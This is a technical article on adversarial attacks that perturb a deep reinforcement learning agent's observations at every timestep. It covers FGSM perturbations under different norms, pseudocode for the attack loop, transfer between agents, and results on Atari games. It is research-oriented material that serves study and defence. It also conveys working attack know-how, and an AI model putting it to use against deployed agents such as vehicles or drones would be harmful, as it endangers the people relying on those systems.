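# Attacks that perturb a deep reinforcement learning agent's observations at every timestep

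## The agent, its observations and the attacker

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the action, often directly from raw input such as the pixels of a game screen. An observation attack makes small, computed changes to this input while the agent is running, without altering the trained network. The agent then acts on slightly wrong information about its surroundings, and its score can fall sharply even when a person couldn't tell the altered input from the original.

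Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, introduced the basic form of the attack, which computes a new perturbation at every timestep of a game. They took the idea from image classification. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), had shown that a network which labels images correctly can mislabel them after a change too small for people to see. They also found that these altered images, called adversarial examples, often make another network trained for the same task fail too. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and harnessing adversarial examples*, gave a way to compute such changes with very little computation. Since a deep reinforcement learning agent also uses a neural network to choose its actions, it might well have the same weakness. By their own account, Huang and colleagues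 were the first to try adversarial examples on a trained agent in operation, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) still credits them with exposing the problem.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

An agent and its environment interact in discrete timesteps. At each timestep, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state and the action, and the agent receives a reward and the next observation. In a video game, the environment is the game emulator, the action is a joystick movement and the reward is the change in score. This process repeats until the episode ends, for instance when the game is over.

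The attack depends on the difference between the environment's state and the agent's observation. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) point out that their agent has no access to the emulator's internal state. It receives only the screen image, and many internal states can produce much the same image.

The policy is the function that turns an observation into an action. A deterministic policy gives one action for each observation; a stochastic policy gives a probability for every available action, and the agent draws from those probabilities. Training looks for a policy with a high return, which is the total reward from some timestep t onward:

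$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point scored a hundred timesteps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point scored now. Discounting is used in training, but reports of attacks mostly leave it out. Huang and colleagues, for example, add up the undiscounted rewards in each episode and average the totals over ten episodes.

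The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

where s′ is the next state. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best action available afterwards. Q-values also put a price on mistakes. If two actions have nearly the same Q-value, it hardly matters which of them the agent takes; if one is far below the other, a single wrong choice is expensive.

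### Five training algorithms

Most experiments on these attacks use agents trained with a few standard algorithms. The oldest is the deep Q-network, or DQN, of Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. Its network estimates each action's Q-value with a separate output, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Training adjusts the weights to bring the two sides of the Bellman equation closer together, using transitions sampled at random from a memory of past play.

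A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) does not use a replay memory. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) ran many copies of the agent in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. An actor outputs action probabilities, and a critic estimates the expected return from the current state. Actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate become more probable.

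*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduces TRPO, which also trains a stochastic policy but sets a fixed limit on how much each update can change the action probabilities on average. TRPO measures this change by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a variant of TRPO, replaces the limit with a penalty or with clipping, so that large policy changes bring no gain during training, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

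DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a deterministic policy for tasks with continuous actions, such as the force applied at a joint. It also trains a critic to estimate Q-values, and uses the critic's gradient to adjust the policy's actions toward higher returns.

### Atari and MuJoCo

Huang and colleagues worked with Atari 2600 games such as Pong and Space Invaders. The raw screen is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels, refreshed 60 times a second. Software reduces it to an 84 by 84 greyscale frame, scales the brightness of each pixel to a number between 0 and 1, and stacks the last four frames. In Pong, the stack shows which way the ball is moving, which a single frame cannot. The network's input therefore consists of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. These pass through two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image, and one ordinary layer of 256 units before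 reaching the outputs, one for each legal action.

The game repeats each chosen action for four frames, so the agent makes 15 decisions per second of play and an attacker has to supply about 900 perturbations a minute. Each network plays only one game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same architecture and training procedure worked for many Atari games, but that a network trained for one game could not play another well. Damage is therefore measured separately for each game, and it can differ a good deal between games.

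The other common test bed is MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Here the agent moves a simulated body, such as a hopping leg, a two-legged walker or a humanoid, by setting the forces at its joints. It observes a vector of mostly joint positions and speeds instead of an image. These vectors are short compared with an Atari input. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives 17 numbers for the walker, 111 for a four-legged "ant" and 376 for the humanoid. The quantities come in different units, and normalisation brings them to comparable scales.

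### What the attacker may change

The agent under attack, the victim, has finished its training, and its weights stay fixed throughout. At every timestep the attacker takes the observation s, adds a perturbation δ and passes s + δ to the victim. The victim's policy π then picks an action from the altered observation. The environment carries out that action, but it does so from the true state:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t + \delta_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon$$

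P stands for the rules of the environment, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make at one timestep. As is common in the literature, these formulas use s for both the true state and the honest observation of it. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) still apply the same definition, almost unchanged, to simulated cars and drones in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*.

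Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS readings. A false reading does not move the car, but it may cause the car to steer into a wall. They built the standard formal model of this situation, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which the attacker is a fixed rule that maps each state to a false one from a permitted set of neighbours. A fixed rule can describe the attack of Huang and colleagues because, with frozen weights, the same observation always leads to the same perturbation.

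The attacker in this setting changes only the agent's observations. Other research on robustness alters the environment, for example the mass of a robot's limbs or the friction under its feet, or adds an opponent whose actions change the true state of the game. In their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by whether they interfere with states, actions, rewards or the model, and count perturbed observations among the most studied forms.

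Tampering during training is another distinct threat. Shortly before Huang and colleagues published, Behzadan and Munir described an attacker who interferes while the agent learns so that it never learns anything useful. Other attackers plant a backdoor. Wu and colleagues describe an attack on teams of agents that uses hidden triggers and falsified rewards during training to produce agents that behave normally until a trigger appears. Both kinds of tampering leave the finished policy defective. The victim of an observation attack has a sound policy, judged by its score, and behaves normally again as soon as the perturbations stop, though they may have already left it in a bad situation.

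An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it causes one wrong label, because the picture's true label is known. An agent's individual actions have no known correct answer to check against. A wrong action may do no harm, because the next action can correct it, or it may lose the whole game. Wu and colleagues also point out that the effect of a perturbation may take several steps to show. The usual measure of success is therefore lost return, the gap between the average return without an attack (the natural reward) and the average return under it (the attack reward). By this measure, an attack fails if it changes nine actions in ten but doesn't lower the average return.

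Earlier work found that an observation attack can make a robot controller break its safety limits without reducing its task reward, a harm that lost return does not measure. Fan and colleagues therefore count safety violations instead. The distinction between safety and return matters less for game-playing agents, because the score is their whole purpose.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

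Without a budget the problem would be trivial, since an attacker could blank the screen. The budget needs a norm, a rule that turns a whole vector of changes into one number. Three are in common use:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. A limit of ε allows the attacker to alter every pixel, but none by more than ε.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
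- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker may spend it all on a few pixels and alter those drastically.

The same numerical limit allows perturbations of very different sizes under the three norms, so Huang and colleagues rescaled the limits. For an input with d entries, they let the ℓ2 norm go up to ε√d and the ℓ1 norm up to εd, which are the norms of a perturbation that changes every entry by exactly ε. An Atari input has d = 28,224. If ε is 1/255, one step on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary digital image, the ℓ∞ limit lets each pixel become one shade lighter or darker. The ℓ2 limit is about 0.66, and the ℓ1 limit is about 110, enough to turn 110 pixels of the stack from black to white.

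This matching favors the ℓ1 attacker in comparisons at equal ε, because it gives that attacker the widest choice of perturbations. Every perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit also lies within the matched ℓ2 limit, and every perturbation within the ℓ2 limit lies within the matched ℓ1 limit, but the reverse does not hold.

Most later work uses ℓ∞. Zhang and colleagues use ε = 1/255 for Atari. Their MuJoCo budgets apply to normalised observations and vary by task, with 0.05 for the walker, 0.075 for the hopper and 0.2 for the ant. Fan and colleagues apply their limit to the raw sensor values, before any normalisation inside the victim, so a budget of 0.05 in their experiments is not equivalent to 0.05 in Zhang's. Budgets are therefore hard to compare unless the experiments share both a task and a convention for measuring the perturbation.

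### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights, so it can calculate exactly how the network's outputs respond to a small change in each input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses this calculation to produce a perturbation in one step. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights, but it can train its own network, compute perturbations against that network, and rely on them to affect the victim too, which is called transfer.

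It was not obvious that attacks would transfer between agents. Image classifiers for the same task often learn from the same fixed set of pictures, but a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own training data by acting, so its random initial weights also influence the data it learns from. Huang and colleagues observe that two agents trained for the same game could therefore rely on quite different features of the screen. They tested transfer in two cases. In the milder one, the attacker knows the training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, and lacks only the victim's random initial weights. In the stricter one, the attacker does not know the algorithm or its settings either. In both cases, the attacker can use the game for training.

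More recent papers use "black-box" for attackers with much less access. Fan and colleagues study an attacker that has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a practice copy of the task, but never queries the victim. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks on teams of agents and removes access to the training environment as well. In its most restrictive setting, the attacker can add perturbations to the observations but cannot read them. Like all the others, even this attacker can alter the victim's input before the victim acts. Whether anyone outside a laboratory could do that is a separate question from how much they know about the network.

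## How one perturbation is computed

At every timestep, the attacker must find the perturbation within the budget that pushes the network's output furthest from normal. Szegedy and colleagues had solved this problem for images with a general-purpose optimiser, which is reliable but slow. Huang and colleagues instead used FGSM, which replaces the network with a linear approximation and uses a short formula to find the best perturbation for that approximation. This method needs less computation, but they accepted that it might succeed somewhat less often.

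### From a linear function to a network

Take a function that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, g(x) = w·x. A perturbation δ changes its value by

$$w\cdot\delta = w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_d\delta_d$$

Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. The attacker can therefore treat the inputs one at a time. Where the weight is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. The best perturbation and the change it causes are

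$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_d|)$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this sum to explain how invisible changes can have large effects. If the d weights have average magnitude m, the output moves by εmd. Each input moves by at most ε, but all d contributions have the same sign and add up. The contributions from random noise have mixed signs and mostly cancel. For 28,224 inputs with weights of equal magnitude, the pattern ε sign(w) moves the output 168 times as far as a random pattern of +ε and −ε typically does (168 is the square root of 28,224).

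A network is not linear, but over short distances its loss J is approximately so. The loss is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from a chosen target. Near an input x,

$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \nabla_x J \cdot \delta$$

The gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss rises with each input, and so takes the place of the weights w. This gives the FGSM formula:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

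The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients in a network, supplies this gradient as well as the one that training uses to adjust the weights and lower the loss on a fixed input.

### Why a linear approximation works on a deep network

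Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers favour components that behave linearly because they make training easier. A common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Huang and colleagues used ReLUs after every hidden layer of their Atari networks. As long as no unit switches between its two modes, the action scores are an exactly linear function of the pixels. The whole network is therefore made up of linear pieces, and Huang and colleagues attribute FGSM's success to these pieces being surprisingly large.

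This view has some theoretical support. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) studied networks with random weights and a single output whose sign is the decision. For an input of length √d, the output and the length of its gradient are both typically around 1. Moving the input a distance of about 1 along the gradient should therefore reverse the sign, provided that the gradient stays nearly constant on the way. They proved that, with high probability, the gradient does stay nearly constant until the length of the move becomes comparable to √d. One step is thus enough, and it is shorter than the input by a factor of about √d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to networks with more layers. These proofs concern networks before training,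 so experiments are needed to test whether the approximation holds for trained ones.

Experiments on image classifiers have produced conflicting evidence about the linear explanation. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, found that a network's average gradient size closely predicted its vulnerability, as it should if the linear term dominates. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, traced the straight line from an image to its FGSM version and located every point where the network passes from one linear piece to another. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of the same length in a random direction, and the gradient along it differed from its starting value by more than 250% on average. They concluded that the assumption behind the linear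 explanation is false.

FGSM can still work when the gradient changes along the step. The actual change in the loss is the dot product of δ and the gradient averaged along the line from the original observation to the perturbed one. The loss rises whenever the components of that average that match δ in sign have a larger total magnitude than those that oppose it, even if the gradient varies a lot along the line. The linear formula can therefore give a useful direction even when it predicts the size of the increase badly.

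Researchers also dispute whether having more inputs makes a network easier to attack, so the number of pixels alone is a poor guide to an agent's vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the sum w·x grows with the number of inputs just as the change w·δ does, so their ratio stays the same. When they enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, a linear classifier became no easier to fool. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that networks with more inputs usually start training with smaller weights, so vulnerability should grow with √d rather than d, where d is the number of inputs.

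Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, mapped the actions an A3C agent chose for inputs around a single Pong frame, with the FGSM direction as one axis and a random direction as the other. The map shows scattered patches of different actions, whereas a linear policy would give a few regions with straight borders. This is direct but limited evidence that the agent's policy is not linear near that frame. Some of the scatter may be chance, since the agent draws its actions at random and each point shows the most common of only seven draws.

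### A loss for an agent without labels

FGSM needs a target to move away from. For images this is the true label. An agent's actions have none, so Huang and colleagues used the agent's own choice. They let a* be the action to which the policy gives the highest probability at the honest observation s, and defined the loss as the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on a*. This reduces to

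$$J(s+\delta) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s+\delta)$$

with a* held fixed. The loss is near zero when the agent is almost certain to take a*, and it grows as that probability falls. Kos and Song independently used the same loss in their experiments on Pong.

Huang and colleagues note that their method is equivalent to one that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced for images in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They introduced it to avoid a side effect of using true labels, which they called label leaking. Because the true label influences the perturbation, networks trained on perturbed images could learn to recognise traces of the label, and then did better on the perturbed images than on the originals.

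Using the agent's own choice assumes that the policy is good. If a* is a mistake, pushing the agent away from it may help. The loss also ignores what the agent does instead. Written out for a policy that turns scores z into probabilities with a softmax (the function defined below), its gradient is

$$\nabla_s J = \sum_{a \ne a^*} \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(\nabla_s z_a - \nabla_s z_{a^*}\big)$$

The attack raises the scores of the other actions relative to a*, and gives more weight to those that were already probable. It ignores how much reward the agent would lose by taking each one. Kos and Song point out that Pong's six legal actions have only three distinct effects (up, down and no movement), so a successful change of action may just replace one "up" with another and do no harm. Later attackers replaced this loss function with ones that target the most harmful action.

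DQN needs an extra device. Its policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, which amounts to giving that action probability 1 and every other action 0. A very small change to the pixels leaves these numbers exactly as they were, except at the rare inputs where two actions tie. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the FGSM formula gives no perturbation at all. Huang and colleagues solved this by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into probabilities:

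$$y_a = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/T}}, \qquad T = 1$$

These probabilities change smoothly with the input and keep the order of the Q-values, so they provide a usable gradient. Only the attacker uses them, and the victim still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

The temperature T controls how the attack divides its effort among the other actions. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.90. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, so the attack promotes the second and third actions almost equally, although the second is much closer to overtaking the first. At T = 0.01, nearly all the effort would go to the second. When Q-values are this close, the choice of T therefore affects which actions the attack promotes. With only two actions, T makes no difference, because it changes only the gradient's size and FGSM uses only the signs.

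This loss also requires a list of actions to score. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) attacked MuJoCo agents, whose actions are continuous, by applying FGSM to the critic to find perturbations that lower its estimate of the expected return. They caution that a lower estimate does not necessarily make the policy choose a worse action.

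### The ℓ2 and ℓ1 versions

The same linear approximation gives a best perturbation for each of the other two norms. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker moves straight along the gradient, so inputs with a larger effect change more. With the radius ε√d of Huang and colleagues, the formula is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\nabla_x J}{\|\nabla_x J\|_2}$$

Under an ℓ1 limit, a unit of change counts the same toward the limit whichever input it is applied to, so the attacker should change the input with the largest gradient. If inputs could take any value, the whole budget εd would go there, but pixels must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker therefore sets the most influential pixel to 0 or 1, whichever raises the loss, then moves to the next most influential until the budget runs out. (Huang and colleagues write the ranking with the gradient over the weights θ, evidently a mistake for the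 input x.) Croce and Hein later proved in *Mind the Box* (2021) that this procedure is optimal for a linear function with inputs between 0 and 1.

An example with three inputs shows the difference. The gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), ε = 0.1, and the perturbation keeps every input within its valid range. The gain is the predicted rise in the loss, ∇ₓJ·δ. The last column gives the gain with all three norms limited to 0.1, without the factors √d and d.

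| Norm | Limit | Best perturbation | Gain | Gain with a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| ℓ2 | 0.1 × √3 ≈ 0.173 | (0.151, −0.076, 0.038) | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| ℓ1 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | (0.3, 0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With the scaled limits the ℓ1 attack is the strongest, and with equal limits it is the weakest. The ranking reflects the way the scaled limits nest, which a short calculation confirms. If no entry of δ exceeds ε, its squared length is at most dε², so its ℓ2 norm is at most ε√d. A vector's ℓ1 norm, in turn, is never more than √d times its ℓ2 norm, so any δ within the ℓ2 limit has an ℓ1 norm of at most εd. For the predicted gains this means

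$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x J\|_1 \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\|\nabla_x J\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon d\,\|\nabla_x J\|_\infty$$

The three are equal only if every input has a gradient of the same magnitude. The more the gradient is concentrated in a few inputs, the larger the ℓ1 attacker's advantage, at least until the perturbed pixels reach their minimum or maximum values.

If ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations do more damage at equal ε, part of the difference therefore comes from how the comparison is set up. The inequalities don't explain all of it, because they apply only to the linear approximation. An ℓ1 attack changes a few pixels by large amounts, and the gradient at the starting point may predict the loss poorly after changes that large.

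Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the same scaling because it keeps the typical change per pixel constant across norms and image sizes. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead sets the ℓ2 radius to ε without scaling it, so the same stated ε permits a much smaller perturbation than in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

### The budgets on an Atari screen

At ε = 0.001, a value that Huang and colleagues tested, each limit is about a quarter of its size in the earlier example with ε = 1/255:

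- ℓ∞: every pixel value may change by up to 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step.
- ℓ2: the perturbation may have a length of up to 0.168. Spent on a single pixel, that would be about 43 brightness steps.
- ℓ1: the changes may add up to about 28, enough to drive some 28 pixel values across their full range.

The ℓ∞ perturbation is so small that rounding the image to 8-bit brightness levels erases it. The attacker therefore has to add it after the software converts those levels to decimal numbers, which affects whether the attack is practical.

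The ℓ1 perturbation changes only about one in a thousand of the input values, but a person could see it. Few pixels start at the far end of their range, so the budget usually covers more than 28 pixels. Croce and Hein calculate that, for pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best step changes more than twice as many pixels as the budget's number, or over 56 here. In one Pong example from Huang and colleagues, the best ℓ1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

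### The attack, step by step

The complete ℓ∞ attack repeats the calculation for every observation:

```
s = first observation
until the episode ends:
    y      = network's action probabilities at s
             (for DQN: softmax of the Q-values, T = 1)
    a_star = action with the highest probability in y
    J      = -log y[a_star]
    grad   = gradient of J with respect to s    (one backward pass)
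    s_adv  = s + epsilon * sign(grad)
    action = victim's choice, given s_adv
    s      = next observation, after the environment
             has carried out the action from its true state
```

The ℓ2 and ℓ1 versions change only the line that computes `s_adv`. The attacker runs the network forward once to find a* and backward once to find the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker runs both passes on its own network instead of the victim's.

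A perturbation can be computed fast enough to keep up with a game. On Pong, Tekgul and Marchal measured about 1.3 milliseconds per perturbation against a DQN agent, and 2.1 against agents trained with PPO and with A2C, a relative of A3C. The attacker had about 16 milliseconds between screen frames, after allowing for the victim's own computation. Kos and Song found that, on Pong at ε = 0.001, computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between did as much damage as computing one every frame.

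The loop assumes that the attacker can change more than the incoming image. The observation s is a stack of four frames, and FGSM changes all four at once. The three older frames are already in the victim's memory when the newest one arrives. Tekgul and Marchal point out that the attacker must therefore rewrite that memory too.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, lists FGSM among the attacks that researchers borrowed from image classification without adapting them to reinforcement learning. The substitute for the label is the only part of the loop specific to an agent. Each perturbation depends only on the current observation, not on the reward or what happens later in the episode. Later methods take several smaller gradient steps per observation, as PGD does, or use estimates of future reward to choose the direction of the perturbation.

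## What the first experiments showed

Huang and colleagues released their results on 8 February 2017. Their experiments varied the algorithm used to train the victim agent and how much the attacker knew about the agent's network.

### Four games and three algorithms

Huang and colleagues chose the games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders for variety. Chopper Command and Space Invaders, for instance, have several enemies on screen at once. They trained agents for each game with DQN, TRPO and A3C, which gives twelve combinations of game and algorithm. All three algorithms trained the same small network, with about 680,000 weights for a game with six actions, so differences between algorithms can't come from the architecture.

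For each combination of game and training algorithm, the researchers trained five policies from different random initial weights. They kept up to three policies that came within 80% of the maximum score over the last ten training iterations. Only one policy qualified for Seaquest with A3C, so the whole experiment covers at most 34 agents.

Dropping the weak policies makes sense because the attack assumes that the agent's preferred action is a good one, and a weak agent's score has little room to fall. It also means that the results describe only successful agents.

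Scores in these games can vary a lot between episodes, and each average covers only ten episodes, so a small gap between two averages is weak evidence of a real difference. The large drops are much stronger evidence. None of the agents had any protection against perturbations.

### Attacks with access to the weights

In the white-box experiments, the attacker used the victim's own network to compute FGSM perturbations under each of the three norms and for several values of ε. Small perturbations significantly lowered the return in every game and for every training algorithm.

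Huang and colleagues found that, in many cases, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the average return by half or more, even though a change that small would be lost in 8-bit rounding. That reduction is the only one they state as a figure in the text, and they show the average returns in plots. The size of the loss varied with the game and the algorithm.

At equal ε, the ℓ1 attacks did the most damage. The scaled budgets favour the ℓ1 attacker, so this ranking is partly expected. Even so, an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can sharply reduce the score by changing a few pixels a lot.

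Two examples from Pong, each taken from a single timestep of a DQN agent's play, show what the perturbations look like. In each, the agent picks a good action when it sees the original screen but a different one when the perturbation is added, which makes it miss the ball and lose the point.

The first example uses the ℓ∞ limit, and the two screens look identical. In the second, under the ℓ1 limit, the best perturbation draws a "fake" ball lower than the real one. FGSM doesn't identify objects, so the ball appeared only because the most influential pixels happened to form that shape. This suggests that the network was responding to small bright patches in that area, as a competent Pong player should. A person could also understand the false information in the ℓ1 perturbation, whereas the ℓ∞ perturbation has no visible meaning. Huang and colleagues chose these timesteps as illustrations, so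 the examples don't show how often one perturbation makes the agent lose a point.

Kos and Song supported the basic finding in concurrent experiments with their own A3C agent on Pong. They found that FGSM succeeded at far smaller perturbation sizes than random noise did.

### Attacks computed on another agent

Huang and colleagues then tested attackers without access to the victim's weights. For an attacker who knows the training algorithm, they computed the perturbations on another retained policy for the same game and algorithm. For an attacker who doesn't, they used a policy trained with a different algorithm. They tried every available pairing of attacker and victim, but could not include Seaquest with A3C in the same-algorithm test because it had only one policy.

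The attacks did less damage when the attacker knew less. Perturbations from another policy trained with the same algorithm did less damage than white-box ones, and perturbations from a policy trained with a different algorithm did even less. But even these significantly lowered the return in most games, especially at larger ε.

This result was surprising because each agent gathers its own training data. A Pong agent that learns early to hit the ball at a steep angle may rarely see the rallies that make up most of another agent's experience. Training algorithms also differ in the data they use, since DQN keeps reusing old transitions while A3C and TRPO learn from what the current policy has just done.

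The linear approximation behind FGSM shows how little the two networks need to have in common. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the observation, and g′ the gradient of the loss on the attacker's own network. The attacker adds ε sign(g′), and the predicted rise in the victim's loss is

$$\varepsilon \sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g'_i) = \varepsilon\,(2p-1)\,\|g\|_1$$

Here p is the share of the victim's total gradient magnitude at inputs where the two gradients have the same sign. In a white-box attack p is 1, so the attack has its full effect. For two unrelated networks p is about one half, so the effects cancel.

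If p is only 0.55, the transferred perturbation has 10% of the white-box effect. This is still about 17 times the typical effect of a random pattern on an Atari input, which is 1/168 of the white-box effect if all gradients have equal magnitude. The attacker can also make up for poor agreement with a larger budget, which fits the finding that transfer between algorithms worked best at larger ε. The formula holds only where the linear approximation does, so it explains the pattern but doesn't predict the exact losses.

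For most combinations of game and algorithm, ℓ1 perturbations computed for an agent trained with a different algorithm did nearly as much damage as white-box ones. Huang and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that any agent that has learned to find the ball should be misled by the fake one, whichever algorithm trained it. Another is that a Pong agent can't do worse than lose every point, so two attacks that both cause this look equally effective even if one is much stronger.

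The "black-box" attacks were easier than the term implies, because all the agents shared one architecture and one way of preparing the screen images. Even an attacker who didn't know the training algorithm was using the victim's architecture. These results therefore don't show whether perturbations transfer between networks with different architectures.

A month earlier, Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, reported that perturbations could transfer between two DQN networks. They took 100 observations from the memory of an agent learning Pong and perturbed them with FGSM and with JSMA, a method that changes the most influential inputs. They then trained a second network of similar architecture on the same memory. More than 70% of the perturbations also affected the second network.

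This is a much milder test than the one Huang and colleagues ran. Both networks learned from the same recorded experience, so the main reason to doubt transfer between agents did not apply. Behzadan and Munir also counted changes in the networks' outputs on single observations instead of measuring lost return. Their agent was a fairly weak player, with a winning average of 51% against a simple computer opponent after regular training, and the test used copies of the network from various stages of that training.

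Behzadan and Munir's main attack interferes with the victim's training, so it corrupts the weights, which Huang and colleagues did not change. They first trained an adversarial DQN with the reward reversed, so that it learned to lose. During the victim's training, they used this network to choose the action they wanted the victim to prefer, and computed the perturbation on a replica that learned alongside the victim. The victim's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed agent and stayed there.

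### Directions shared across games

If perturbations transfer between agents that have seen different screens, something other than the training data must make the agents alike. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for this shared cause in the games. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for an environment with states, actions and rewards.) She tested whether a perturbation computed for one screen also works on other screens, other agents and other games.

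Korkmaz's procedure starts with a single observation from a random episode. An optimiser searches for a small perturbation that changes the agent's action there. Korkmaz keeps only the direction of this perturbation, scales it to a fixed ℓ2 length κ, and adds the same vector to every observation of a different episode. She sets κ low enough that Gaussian noise of the same length has almost no effect, so a large drop in performance must come from the vector's direction.

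She reports the damage as an impact,

$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{natural score} - \text{score under attack}}{\text{natural score} - \text{worst score}}$$

where the worst score is what the agent gets if it takes the worst available action in every state. An impact of 0 means no damage and an impact of 1 means that the attack was as bad as choosing the worst action every time. The victims were agents trained with double DQN, a refinement of DQN, and each result averages ten episodes. The following table gives the impacts for directions found with an elastic-net method, which favours perturbations concentrated in fewer pixels.

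| Game | New direction at every step | One direction from the same game | One direction from another game | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

In five of the six games, perturbing every observation in one fixed direction did at least as much damage as computing a new perturbation at each step, even though the new perturbations were fitted to the current screen. In JamesBond, for example, the new perturbations pushed the agent toward different actions in different states, and many of those errors did little harm. The fixed direction kept pushing it toward one action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles. In CrazyClimber,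 71% of the changed actions became the same action, and the agent got stuck in a state that almost any other action would have let it leave.

The results across games are less consistent than the table suggests. Korkmaz also computed directions with the method of Carlini and Wagner, a standard optimiser for finding the smallest perturbation that changes a network's decision. These directions, when taken from another game, had an impact of 0.97 on Pong and 0.92 on RoadRunner, but only 0.30 on JamesBond. On BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, they had no more impact than the noise. Whether a direction from one game works in another therefore depends on the pair of games and on the method used to compute the direction.

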